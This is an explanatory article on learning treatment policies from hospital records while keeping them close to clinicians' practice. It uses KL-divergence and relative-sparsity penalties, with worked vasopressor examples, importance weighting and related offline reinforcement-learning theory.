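# Keeping Learned Treatment Policies Close to the Standard of Care: Relative Sparsity and KL Penalties

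## Learning treatment rules from records of past care

Offline policy learning estimates a treatment rule from a fixed set of past records, without testing new treatments on patients. Hospital records already contain each patient's condition, what the clinicians did, and what followed, but not what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not receive. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting tension in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. A rule that imitates clinicians stays close to the treatments in the records but ignores outcomes, so it reproduces current practice. If a rule is chosen only for its estimated benefit, it tends to favour treatments that clinicians rarely gave in comparable cases, where the estimates are extrapolations.

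Two penalties can keep a learned rule between these extremes. A Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty limits how far the probabilities of treatment depart from current practice, and a relative sparsity penalty limits how many of the rule's coefficients change. Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie introduced the second penalty in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems* (2023) and combined it with a KL penalty in *Inference for relative sparsity* (2026). Their main case is the decision whether to give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, to intensive care patients whose pressure has fallen too low.

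### Policies, rewards and values

A policy gives the probability of each treatment for a patient with recorded characteristics s, such as blood pressure and heart rate. The reward is the outcome score that the hospital wants to raise. In the vasopressor case, it is mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, at the end of a short treatment window. The value of a policy is the average reward that would result if clinicians followed it.

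Weisenthal and colleagues give their policies a logistic form. Each characteristic has a coefficient; multiplying each characteristic by its coefficient and adding up the results gives a score, b·s. The probability of treatment is then

P(treat | s) = expit(b·s) = exp(b·s) / (1 + exp(b·s)).

The expit function turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, −1.39 gives about 0.2, and 2.2 gives about 0.9. Raising one characteristic by one unit multiplies the odds of treatment by the exponential of its coefficient, so a clinician can see from the coefficient's sign and size whether that characteristic raises or lowers the odds and by how much. A score of this kind cannot express a rule such as "treat when heart rate is either very low or very high" unless the analyst adds further terms, for example heart rate squared.

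The method uses two policies of this form. The behavioural policy, with coefficients b, is fitted to the decisions that clinicians made in the data. The suggested policy, with coefficients β, is the new one that the method proposes. The analyst first finds the b that makes the recorded decisions most probable, then holds it fixed while searching for β, because b would stop describing existing care if the search could also pull it towards the new policy.

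### A stand-in for the standard of care

The standard of care is the treatment practice that medicine accepts at the time. Weisenthal and colleagues largely equate it with the behavioural policy. This is convenient because clinicians' decisions are recorded, while the standard itself is often not defined anywhere precisely enough to compute with. Prasad, Reisner and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling of Usual Care*, call usual care for starting vasopressors "ill-defined" and built a description of it from the records of 589 septic patients with low blood pressure in one emergency department.

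A policy fitted to a whole hospital's records only approximates the standard of care, because it averages over the hospital's clinicians. *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (2020) models recorded care as a noisy version of a consensus treatment, which individual physicians follow to varying degrees. The noise can be large. *Variation in Corticosteroid Prescribing Practices for Patients With Septic Shock* (Soni, Minturn and colleagues, 2025) found that 24.3% of 5,322 patients in 26 American intensive care units received a corticosteroid within two days of starting a vasopressor. Among the 115 physicians with enough patients to compare, the share ranged from 2.9% to 83.3%. Some of that spread must come from chance and differences between patients. After adjustment, 10.1% of the variation was attributable to physicians and 16.5% to the units.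 Still, a model that contains only patient characteristics would assign the same probability to all patients who share those characteristics, and that probability might not match the habits of any of their physicians.

Recorded care can also depart from written guidelines. *Impact of the Japanese clinical practice guidelines for management of sepsis* (Ohbe, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025) measured adherence to 26 recommendations among 213,099 patients in 791 hospitals. Adherence ranged from 0.5%, for adding a second steroid to hydrocortisone in septic shock, to 98.7%, for avoiding a particular hormone in kidney injury. Of the 26 recommendations, 24 were weak ones that leave room for judgement, so low adherence is not necessarily bad care. But a suggested policy close to the behavioural policy is close to what clinicians did, including any mistakes.

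### Estimating a value without following the policy

The obvious way to find the value of a suggested policy would be to follow it for a while and average the rewards. Importance weighting is a substitute that uses only the old records. It reweights recorded patients by how much more or less often the new policy would have made the recorded choice:

weight = (probability of the recorded treatment under β) / (probability of the recorded treatment under b).

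The estimated value is the average of weight times reward. The weight comes from comparing how probable a complete record is under the new and old policies. That probability is the product of three factors: how often patients of that kind arrive, how likely they are to get that treatment, and how likely the outcome is given the patient and the treatment. Changing the policy changes only the second factor, so the other two cancel in the ratio of new to old, leaving the ratio of treatment probabilities.

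Suppose there are ten similar patients with low blood pressure. Clinicians treated two of them, whose final pressure averaged 66 mmHg, and left eight untreated, whose final pressure averaged 56. The observed average is 58. The behavioural policy therefore treats such patients with probability 0.2. Now consider a policy that treats half. Each treated patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each untreated patient a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The estimated value is

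(2 × 2.5 × 66 + 8 × 0.625 × 56) / 10 = 61.

The same calculation works for policies that depart further from past care, but the estimate rests on less evidence. One measure of this is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would carry the same information. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

| Share treated under the policy | Weight, treated patient | Weight, untreated patient | Estimated value (mmHg) | Effective sample, out of 10 |
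|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (current care) | 1 | 1 | 58 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.625 | 61 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 0.125 | 65 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 66 | 2 |

Treating everyone has the highest estimate, but that estimate depends on the outcomes of just two people. If one of them had finished 10 mmHg higher, the observed average would rise by 1, the estimate for treating half by 2.5, and the estimate for treating everyone by 5. This sensitivity grows as the recorded choice becomes rarer. If clinicians had treated only one such patient in a hundred, a policy that treats half would give that patient a weight of 50.

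Treatment often involves a series of decisions, and a patient's weight is then the product of the ratios for each decision. With the numbers above and ten decisions, a patient who got the drug every time would have a weight of 2.5 to the tenth power, or about 9,500, while a patient who never got it would have a weight of about 0.009. Analysts commonly divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, as Weisenthal and colleagues do in their 2026 paper on treatment with several decisions. This makes the estimate more stable, but it cannot provide outcomes for patients who are missing from the records.

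The collapse happens in real data, even with conservative policies. Pei and colleagues trained one policy only to predict clinicians' choices of fluids and vasopressors every four hours. On 500 held-out patients, its effective sample size was 2.46, even with a cap on the ratio at each step. The policy differed only a little from the fitted behavioural policy at each decision, but the differences compounded over the stay. The collapse can also happen with few decisions. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied 44,894 Korean stroke patients with only two decision points each and reports an effective sample size of 0.21%, or about 94 patients. Rhee attributes this to rare treatments, such as an anticoagulant alone, which only 2.5% of the patients received.

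### What has to be true

Interpreting the weighted average as the value patients would experience under the new policy requires four assumptions. Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is the one the same treatment would have produced if the new policy had chosen it. No interference means that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome. A vaccine would violate this assumption, but a blood pressure drug presumably would not. Positivity means that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving every treatment. Without it, the weight has a zero in its denominator and there are no outcomes to reweight.

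No unmeasured confounding means that no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In the steroid data of Soni and colleagues, patients who received early steroids died in hospital more often than the others (45.7% against 32.5%), but they were also sicker to begin with. The records included a severity score, so an analyst could adjust for this difference. If severity had not been recorded, the drug would have looked more harmful than it was. When there are several decisions, the assumption has to hold at each of them.

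Positivity can be checked, as Weisenthal and colleagues point out, and they tested it in their preliminary analysis. The check should use the raw records rather than a fitted logistic policy. An expit function with finite coefficients never returns exactly 0 or 1, so the fitted policy will assign some chance of treatment even to a group that clinicians never treat. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding has no such test, because the records lack the variables whose influence would need to be measured. Consistency and no interference are judged mostly on plausibility, and both seem reasonable in the vasopressor case.

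The weights also depend on a good model of clinicians' decisions, which analysts can check with a calibration curve. They take patients held out from fitting, group them by predicted probability of treatment, and compare the predictions with the share of each group that clinicians treated. In both of their papers, Weisenthal and colleagues found the match close enough to keep the logistic form. But a good match does not rule out confounding, because a model can predict how often clinicians treat a group of patients without accounting for why they treated some and not others.

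### Two ways to measure a change of policy

A penalty here is an amount that the analyst subtracts from the estimated value while searching for β. The L1 penalty, also known as the Lasso, is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of a set of numbers, usually the coefficients themselves. It grows at the same rate however small a coefficient is, so a coefficient that adds less to the estimated value than to the penalty is set to exactly zero. A penalty on squared values flattens near zero and tends to leave many small coefficients in place. Relative sparsity applies the L1 penalty to the differences between β and b, so a coefficient stays at the clinicians' value unless changing it raises the estimated value by more than it raises the penalty. If β differs from b by 0.3 for blood pressure and by 0.1 for heart rate, the L1 distance is 0.4.

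KL divergence compares two policies' treatment probabilities rather than directly comparing their coefficients. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each treatment's probability under the first policy to its probability under the second, averaged using the first policy's probabilities. It is zero when the policies agree and grows as they move apart. In the example of ten patients, the divergence from current care, which treats 20%, is 0.19 for the policy that treats half and 1.36 for the policy that treats 90%.

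The divergence depends on which policy comes first. For the policy that treats half the patients, it is 0.22 with the new policy first and 0.19 with current care first, a small difference. For the policy that treats everyone, it is 1.61 with the new policy first but infinite with current care first, because clinicians sometimes withhold the drug and the new policy would never withhold it. Weisenthal and colleagues put the behavioural policy, here current care, first in their 2026 definition.

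Neither measure can replace the other. A suggested policy might have a tiny KL divergence from current care but change every coefficient slightly, leaving a clinician with a long list of changes to understand. Another might change only one coefficient, but by enough that half the patients get a different treatment.

### Reasons for staying close

The statistical reason to keep the suggested policy close to the behavioural policy is that the ratios in the weights then stay near 1, so more of the recorded patients count towards the estimate. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes deriving the new policy from a model of clinicians' own decisions, on the ground that value estimates for policies from offline reinforcement learning vary too much to be of clear practical use. Pei and colleagues offer a rough demonstration of the statistical benefit at a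 second site with 571 patients. They blended each candidate policy with the local behavioural policy, so that no treatment probability differed from the clinicians' by more than a factor of 20, and added further limits on the weights. The effective sample size for an imitation policy then never fell below 97 at any time step in any of the three test groups. They had also cut the number of treatment options from 25 to five, so the blending may account for only part of the improvement.

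Keeping a policy close to the standard of care may also protect patients when the reward is incomplete. Weisenthal and colleagues acknowledge that final blood pressure is an oversimplified target. Vasopressors can starve organs of blood and disturb the heart's rhythm, and a reward based on pressure alone omits these harms. Clinicians presumably weigh them, along with the risk of death, so a policy near theirs reflects some of that caution. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on clinicians' recorded decisions being sound on the points the reward omits, and the variation among physicians and hospitals gives some reason to doubt that they are.

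Relative sparsity is meant particularly to make it easier to explain how a new treatment rule differs from current practice. If only one coefficient has changed, a doctor who asks why the two differ can get a short answer. Statistics Views' *Lay Abstract for Statistics in Medicine Article* gives the example of a new model that considers many patient characteristics, as current care does, and differs from it only in the emphasis on heart rate. The doctor knows what changed but still has to judge whether the change makes medical sense.

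Finally, Weisenthal and colleagues hypothesize that clinicians will adopt a modest change more readily than a dramatic one. Practice does change slowly. Ohbe and colleagues found that after the Japanese sepsis guideline appeared, adherence to most of its recommendations rose by less than three percentage points. Finding out whether a rule that alters only one or two coefficients would fare any better requires studies with clinicians, because records of past care cannot settle it.

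## Penalising distance from clinicians' recorded policy

A KL penalty puts a price on moving away from current practice. The analyst looks for the coefficients β that maximise

(estimated value of β) − γ × (KL divergence between the suggested and behavioural policies).

The penalty weight γ has the units of the reward. In the vasopressor case, γ = 2 means that one more unit of divergence is worthwhile only if it raises average blood pressure by at least 2 mmHg. When γ = 0, the objective is the estimated value alone, and as γ grows, the solution approaches the behavioural policy.

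Weisenthal and colleagues (2026) also need the penalty for a mathematical reason. The policy with the highest value treats every patient who can expect to gain and nobody else. A logistic rule can approach probabilities of 0 and 1 only if its coefficients grow without bound, so no finite β is best and a confidence interval has nothing to cover. Any γ above zero makes the best coefficients finite. The penalised policy then becomes the quantity they want to estimate. This is unusual, because statisticians mostly add a penalty to stabilise their estimate of a quantity that does not depend on the penalty.

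### From robots to patients

The objective comes from robotics. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), wanted to improve a policy in steps, none of which would make it worse. They proved that the true value of a new policy is at least

(approximate value of the new policy) − constant × (largest KL divergence in any situation).

The approximate value is calculated from the situations that the old policy encountered, so it becomes unreliable as the new policy moves away from the old one. If the robot's designers maximise this lower bound at every step, the true value never falls. The penalty's constant is 4εd/(1 − d)², where ε is the largest amount by which any action does better or worse than the old policy's average, and d is the weight of a reward relative to the same reward one step earlier. For ε = 1 and d = 0.99 the constant is 39,600, so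 the penalty would allow only very small steps. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a cap on the divergence. Capping it in every situation would have created too many constraints for the problem to be practical to solve, so they capped the average over situations, which they call a "heuristic approximation". In their experiments, the average cap performed about as well as the stricter one.

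Weisenthal and colleagues apply the same form of penalty to old records, where it has to limit the policy's total distance from the clinicians' recorded policy, rather than the size of each update as in TRPO. With TRPO, a robot follows its first policy, updates to a second, follows that one for a while, and then uses the second as the reference for the next update. Many small updates can take it far from its first policy, but each one also produces fresh data about the region it is entering. In healthcare, as Weisenthal and colleagues pointed out in 2023, the analyst chooses the penalty weight once. The reference stays at the clinicians' recorded policy, and no new data arrive to correct a mistake.

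### Two orders of KL, two solutions

The order of the two policies in the KL divergence can matter a great deal. Suppose clinicians treat a share q of patients with the same recorded characteristics, and the new policy would treat a share p. Let the effect be the average reward with treatment minus the average reward without it. A small increase in p raises the value in proportion to the effect, so the best p is where the effect equals γ times the rate at which the divergence grows with p.

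With the new policy first, the divergence is

KL(new, old) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Its slope with respect to p is the log-odds of p minus the log-odds of q. The solution is therefore

log-odds(p) = log-odds(q) + effect/γ.

With the old policy first, the divergence is

KL(old, new) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Its slope is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), and the best p solves

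effect = γ (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

Suppose clinicians treat 30% of the group, the effect is 2 mmHg and γ is 2. KL(new, old) raises the log-odds from −0.85 to 0.15, which gives p = 0.538. With KL(old, new), the equation reduces to p² = 0.3, which gives p = 0.548, a negligible difference.

In the earlier example, clinicians treated two of ten patients, and the apparent effect of treatment was 10 mmHg. The best policy treats half of such patients at γ = 7.2 under KL(new, old) and at γ = 8.3 under KL(old, new). For the best policy to treat 90% of them, the analyst would have to lower γ to 2.8 under KL(new, old) or 1.3 under KL(old, new). The same γ therefore does not give the same degree of caution under both orders.

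The orders come apart when clinicians rarely give the treatment. The table holds the effect at five times γ.

| Share clinicians treat | New share, KL(new, old) | New share, KL(old, new) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 87% |
| 10% | 94% | 82% |
| 1% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 80% |
| 0% | 0% | 80% |

Penalising KL(new, old) multiplies the clinicians' odds of treatment by a fixed factor, here e⁵ or about 148, so zero odds stay at zero. KL(old, new) averages over what clinicians did, so a treatment they never gave has no weight. When q is zero, the divergence is −log(1 − p), which grows as the new policy leaves fewer patients untreated, and the best p is 1 − γ/effect whenever the effect exceeds γ.

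The 80% in the bottom row should worry an analyst, because any estimate of the effect in that group must extrapolate from other patients. In *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) show formally that, under KL(old, new), it may be impossible to identify the best policy from the records if the search includes treatments that clinicians never gave. They therefore restrict the search to treatments that appear in the data for each kind of patient.

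The 2026 paper uses KL(old, new), the same order as TRPO. The 2023 paper gives a KL-penalised objective only as background and writes it as KL(new, old), although its remark that minimising the divergence is the same as maximising likelihood fits KL(old, new). The order that Weisenthal and colleagues settled on has a practical advantage, because they can estimate KL(old, new) by averaging, over the recorded patients, the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the treatments actually given. With a series of decisions, KL(new, old) would instead average over the courses of illness that the new policy would produce, and estimating that requires the unstable weights again.

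An advantage of KL(new, old) is that the solution stays logistic when the old rule is logistic and the effect is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics. If the weights are c, the new coefficients are β = b + c/γ, so a larger γ shrinks every change without removing any of them. Under KL(old, new), the ideal p for each patient generally does not follow a logistic curve, so the fitted β is a compromise across patients.

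### Multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor

The solution under KL(new, old) has a close relative in causal inference. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, asks what would happen to outcomes if every patient's odds of treatment rose or fell by a chosen factor δ. The propensity score is the probability of treatment given the recorded characteristics, and the intervention replaces q with

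δq / (δq + 1 − q).

With δ = 1.5, a patient's probability rises from 50% to 60%, from 25% to 33%, or from 5% to only 7.3%. *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Incremental Effects* (2022) notes that this shift is an exponential tilt, meaning that it multiplies each option's probability by an exponential factor and rescales. The same operation solves the KL(new, old) problem. If the effect is the same for every patient, the penalised policy is Kennedy's intervention with δ = exp(effect/γ), so δ = 1.5 corresponds to an effect of about 0.4γ.

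Kennedy's intervention does not need positivity. Patients who were certain to receive the treatment, or certain not to, keep their probabilities, so the analyst never has to guess at outcomes that nobody experienced. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, consider this especially useful for treatment over several time points, where violations of positivity are more likely. In Kennedy's example, a trial that randomised patients between treatment and no treatment at each of ten time points would need nearly 12,000 patients to bring the chance of missing at least one of the 1,024 possible sequences below 1%. Varying δ gives a single curve of average outcome against treatment intensity, however many time points there are.

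But Kennedy calls these effects "more descriptive than prescriptive". A fixed δ above 1 raises the odds of treatment for patients it harms as well as for those it helps. The penalised policy uses a different factor for each kind of patient, above 1 where the estimated effect is positive and below 1 where it is negative. It is therefore a recommendation, but it depends on getting each group's effect right. Kennedy's curve could serve as a first check in the vasopressor case. If raising everyone's odds of treatment by half barely changes average outcomes, treating more patients would achieve little, and a modest change of policy would need to improve outcomes by better choosing which patients to treat.

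### How much data the penalised problem needs

Theory published in 2026 gives fairly complete answers for simple versions of the problem. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies the case with one decision per patient, finite numbers of patient types (S) and treatments (A), and rewards between 0 and 1. The penalty is KL(new, old), and a policy's error is how far its penalised objective falls below the best achievable value.

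Their results depend on a coverage coefficient C. The importance weight of a treatment for a given patient type is its probability under the best penalised policy divided by its probability under the recorded policy, and C is the largest such weight over all patient types and treatments. The coverage condition is that C is finite. Researchers call this condition single-policy concentrability because the records need to cover only the best policy, not every policy that the search might consider. Under KL(new, old) and rewards between 0 and 1, C cannot exceed exp(1/γ).

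With n patients, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Ji and colleagues find that the error is of order

- S·A·C/(γn) when γ is above about √(S·A·C/n);
- √(S·A·C/n) when γ is below that.

They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of patients therefore cuts the error to a quarter under a strong penalty but only to a half under a weak one. With ten patient types, two treatments, C = 5 and 10,000 patients, the switch between these two rates comes at a γ of about 0.1. The error falls faster under a strong penalty because the penalty gives the objective a definite peak, and near that peak a small error in the policy lowers the objective only slightly.

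For KL(old, new), Zhao and colleagues show that on the order of S·A·C²/(γε) records are enough to bring the error below a small ε. Earlier analyses of KL(old, new) required a number proportional to 1/ε². The new rate is the best possible in ε, but it is not known whether the number of records must grow with C². This dependence on C matters in practice because exp(1/γ) does not limit C under KL(old, new). In the table row where clinicians treat 0.1%, the ratio is 800 under KL(old, new) and 129 under KL(new, old).

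Hospital treatment usually involves a sequence of decisions, and chance affects what happens between them. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, extends the theory for KL(new, old) to that case. When the penalty is strong, the data requirement grows with the cube of the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of decisions over which rewards still count. Doubling the horizon therefore takes about eight times as much data for the same coverage. Chance also makes coverage harder to guarantee. If a treatment always had the same consequence, the penalty would limit how much more often the best policy produces any given course of illness than clinicians do. When consequences vary, that limit no longer holds, and a course that is uncommon under the best policy may be far rarer still in the records.

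These theorems do not apply directly to the vasopressor analyses. They cover pessimistic methods, in which the analyst reduces each treatment's estimated reward before choosing a policy, by an amount that is larger when fewer patients received the treatment. With ten patient types, two treatments and 95% confidence, Ji and colleagues' formula deducts about 0.52 for a treatment that 100 patients of a given type received and 0.05 for one that 10,000 received, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Weisenthal and colleagues make no such deduction. The theorems also assume that a recorded reward differs from its expected value only by noise, which rules out unmeasured confounding. Only their qualitative conclusions carry over, namely that a stronger penalty makes the penalised policy easier to learn and thin coverage makes it harder.

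### Is KL the right penalty?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation. They study how language models are trained, but the mathematics is the same as for a single treatment decision, with the prompt in place of the patient and the response in place of the treatment. Over-optimisation occurs because a search for the highest estimated reward favours options whose rewards are overestimated, so the estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

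They propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability:

½ × average, under the old policy, of (new probability/old probability − 1)².

For one yes-or-no treatment, a chi-squared penalty alone gives p = q + (effect/γ) × q(1 − q), cut off at 0 and 1, where q is the share of patients clinicians treat and p is the share the new policy treats. If clinicians treat 1% and the effect is five times γ, the new policy treats 6%, compared with 60% under KL(new, old) and 80% under KL(old, new). Huang and colleagues show that KL(new, old) lets a probability grow by a factor of up to exp(R/γ), where R is the range of the reward, whereas their penalty limits the factor to around 1 + R/γ. When R/γ = 5, these limits are about 148 and 6.

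The chi-squared divergence suits the problem because it can be converted into the effective sample size, which measures how much evidence is available for evaluating a policy. Doubling the divergence and adding 1 gives the average squared importance weight, and dividing the number of patients by that average gives the effective sample size. In the example of ten patients, the average squared weight is 1.56 for the policy that treats half, so the effective sample size is 6.4, as found earlier. KL tracks the effective sample size poorly when treatments are rare. Suppose a new policy treats half of a group. If clinicians treated 1%, KL(new, old) is 1.6 and the average squared weight is 25. If they treated 0.01%, KL rises only to 3.9, while the average squared weight rises to 2,500 and the effective sample size is a hundred times smaller.

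Chi-squared is sometimes less strict, though. If clinicians treat 30% and the effect is again five times γ, a chi-squared penalty alone permits treating everyone, whereas KL(old, new) limits treatment to 87%. The records contain plenty of treated patients from that group, so the evidence can support the change, but clinicians might not accept it.

Huang and colleagues' findings are compatible with the 2026 results, in which KL-penalised learning does well with limited coverage, because the two lines of work measure success differently. Ji, Zhao and Liu compare a learned policy with the best penalised policy and include the penalty in the score. Huang and colleagues compare true rewards, without the penalty, and require the learned policy to do nearly as well as any policy that the records cover adequately. A learned policy can pass the first test while failing the second. With a very large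 γ, for instance, the best penalised policy is almost the clinicians' own, so it is easy to find but may be much worse than a well-supported alternative. The 2026 methods also use pessimistic deductions, rather than the KL penalty alone, to guard against exaggerated estimates.

The appropriate test depends on why the analyst added the penalty. If γ represents real drawbacks of departing from practice, such as harms that the reward omits or the difficulty of persuading clinicians, then the penalised objective is the right target, and Weisenthal and colleagues chose it. If the penalty is meant only to protect against estimation error, the criticism applies fully. It may apply even more to KL(old, new), which Huang and colleagues do not analyse but which is the more permissive order for the rarest treatments in the table above. A logistic rule with a few coefficients is less able than a language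 model to single out rare cases, but it can still extrapolate to groups that clinicians hardly ever treated.

### What closeness does for safety

A small change to clinicians' policy should preserve their caution and limit the harm from a mistaken estimate or an unrecorded factor, but neither benefit is guaranteed.

The penalty is averaged over patients, so it can be small even when treatment changes greatly for a few of them. Suppose that 10 patients in every 1,000 belong to a group that clinicians treat 1% of the time, perhaps because the drug is dangerous for them. A new policy treats 80% of that group and leaves the other 990 patients' care unchanged. Within the group, KL(old, new) is 1.54, but over all patients it averages only 0.015. Raising every patient's probability of treatment from 30% to about 38% produces the same average, so the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two policies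 and gives the 10 patients little protection.

TRPO's proof requires a limit on the divergence in every situation, but the practical algorithm limits only the average. The finding that this made little difference comes from tasks such as simulated walking, where a bad moment reduces the reward and the next trial starts afresh. An analyst working with patient records could instead report the divergence for each patient group and limit the largest. Pei and colleagues' factor-of-20 limit is of this kind, although it still allows a probability to rise from 1% to 20%.

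A policy near current practice also corrects clinicians' mistakes only in part. If clinicians give a treatment to 90% of a group and it lowers the reward by exactly γ, the best penalised policy still gives it to 77% of the group under KL(new, old) and to 68% under KL(old, new), even if the estimate of harm is perfectly accurate. Useful treatments that clinicians neglect also remain underused. Under KL(new, old), the policy raises the use of a treatment with a benefit of five times γ only from 0.1% to 13%, and it never introduces a treatment that clinicians have not tried. The penalty depends only on the probabilities of treatment, so it protects bad habits as much as well-founded ones. Closeness is therefore a reasonable default where clinicians are probably right for reasons the records do not show, but a poor one where there is independent evidence, such as a randomised trial, that usual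 care is wrong.

### Penalising value estimates and restricting actions

Two other methods from offline reinforcement learning keep a policy near the data, but they act at different points in the calculation. Both estimate a Q-value, which is the total reward expected from taking an action in a given situation and then following the policy.

Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated values. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the fitting procedure that pushes down the Q-values of actions the new policy favours and pushes up those of actions in the data. They prove that, with a large enough weight α on this term, the estimate of the policy's value is very likely to lie below the true value. For a single decision, the method lowers the estimate by α times the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the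 recorded one, which is the average squared importance weight minus 1. On many benchmark tasks, mostly simulated control problems, it earned two to five times the reward of earlier methods. However, the estimate can be too low, and an analyst might then reject a policy that is an improvement. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this underestimation by using rewards from several consecutive recorded steps, which draws the estimates towards the value of the policy that produced the data.

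Batch-constrained Q-learning limits which actions the policy may choose. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) introduced it in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* after an experiment with a simulated hopping robot. They trained two copies of the same algorithm on identical data, but only one controlled the robot while the data accumulated. The other did much worse in every trial. When trained on a million recorded steps from an expert, the algorithm soon replaced the expert's actions with untried ones whose values it had overestimated. Batch-constrained Q-learning fits a model of the actions that people or machines took in each situation, uses it to generate only similar actions, and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

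Such a filter would exclude treatments that clinicians never give, which KL(old, new) does not do. But the filter would not limit how often the new policy uses the remaining treatments. If clinicians give a drug to 30% of a group, the drug passes the filter, and the new policy may then give it to the whole group because of a small estimated advantage. A KL penalty would allow only a small shift in that case. An analyst can guard against both problems by excluding treatments that the records do not support and penalising divergence among the rest.

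## Penalising the number of changed coefficients

A KL penalty tends to change every coefficient a little, whereas relative sparsity concentrates the change in a few. The 2023 objective of Weisenthal and colleagues selects the β that maximises

(estimated value of β) − λ × (|β₁ − b₁| + |β₂ − b₂| + … + |β_K − b_K|),

where K is the number of patient characteristics in the rule. The ordinary Lasso has zero in place of each b, so weak predictors drop out of the model. Here nothing drops out. If the behavioural policy has a coefficient of 0.4 for lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, and the search leaves that coefficient alone, the suggested policy still uses lactate with a coefficient of 0.4.

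Whether a small change to a coefficient is worthwhile depends on the slope of the estimated value at β = b. For the coefficient of characteristic s_k, that slope is

average of [reward × (treatment − probability of treatment under b) × s_k],

where treatment is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one. The middle factor is large when clinicians treated someone whom they would usually leave untreated. The slope is therefore steep and positive if, among patients with a high s_k, those who unexpectedly got the drug did better than those who unexpectedly went without it.

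In the earlier example of ten similar patients, clinicians treated two (average final pressure 66 mmHg) and left eight untreated (average 56). If the rule has a single coefficient, which multiplies a characteristic equal to 1 for all ten, that coefficient is the log-odds of treatment. The slope is (2 × 66 × 0.8 − 8 × 56 × 0.2)/10 = 1.6, so a small increase in the coefficient is worthwhile only if λ is below 1.6 mmHg per unit.

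### Fitting the reference policy first

Fitting b first preserves it as a description of existing care and also protects the value estimate, because the importance weights are calculated by dividing by b's probabilities. If the search could also adjust b, it might lower the clinicians' probability of treatment in the example from 0.2 to 0.1 while the suggested policy still treated 20% of patients. Each treated patient's weight would then rise from 1 to 2, and each untreated patient's would fall from 1 to 0.89. The estimated value would rise from 58 to 66 mmHg even though no one's care had changed.

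Before fitting either policy, Weisenthal and colleagues divide each characteristic by its standard deviation. Without this step, the choice of units would affect which coefficients change. For example, laboratories report creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in either mg/dL or µmol/L, and one mg/dL is about 88 µmol/L. Changing the creatinine coefficient by 0.88 when the unit is mg/dL has the same effect on treatment as changing it by 0.01 when the unit is µmol/L, but without scaling, the penalty would be about 88 times smaller for µmol/L. After scaling, changing any coefficient by 0.1 changes the difference in log-odds of treatment by 0.1 between two patients who are one standard deviation apart on that characteristic. When treatment involves several decisions, they use the same standard deviation at every time point because the rule has the same coefficients throughout.

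The standard deviation still depends on which patients a hospital admits. The same change to the raw rule is penalised less at a hospital whose patients vary less, so two hospitals using the same λ may not be applying the same standard.

The next step is to check calibration, which Weisenthal and colleagues did in their work on inference by averaging the calibration curves from 100 splits of the records. A good fit is particularly important for relative sparsity because b also defines what counts as an unchanged coefficient, and a calibration curve cannot fully check that. Suppose a quarter of patients have a very low heart rate and a quarter have a very high one, and clinicians treat half of each group and 10% of everyone else. A logistic score with a single term for heart rate would give that term a coefficient near zero and assign everyone a probability of about 30%. The calibration would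 look perfect, because clinicians do treat 30% of patients overall. But a suggested policy that left the coefficient at zero would ignore heart rate, even though clinicians take it into account.

### Why the best coefficients are infinite

For a single decision, the value of a policy is

average of [expected reward without treatment + effect(s) × p(s)],

where p(s) is the policy's probability of treating a patient with characteristics s and effect(s) is the expected gain from treating that patient. The value is a straight-line function of each p(s), so its maximum lies at one end of the line. If the effect is positive, the best p(s) is 1, and if it is negative, the best p(s) is 0. With several decisions, Weisenthal and colleagues start from the last one, where the same argument applies, and work backwards. Given the best choices later on, each earlier choice also has a best option, and mixing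 it with the other option can only lower the average reward.

In the ten-patient example, the estimated value under a logistic rule is 56 + 10 × expit(β). It is 64.8 mmHg at β = 2, 65.8 at β = 4 and 65.997 at β = 8, and it keeps rising towards 66 as β grows. An optimisation routine that maximised the value alone would stop at some large coefficient, whose size would depend more on the routine's stopping rule than on the data.

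### Shrinkage against counting

The most direct way to limit the number of changed coefficients would be an L0 penalty, which subtracts λ for each coefficient that differs from its behavioural counterpart, however large the difference. Statisticians often avoid L0 because it can require comparing every possible subset of coefficients. This is a minor obstacle in the vasopressor case, where nine characteristics give only 512 subsets.

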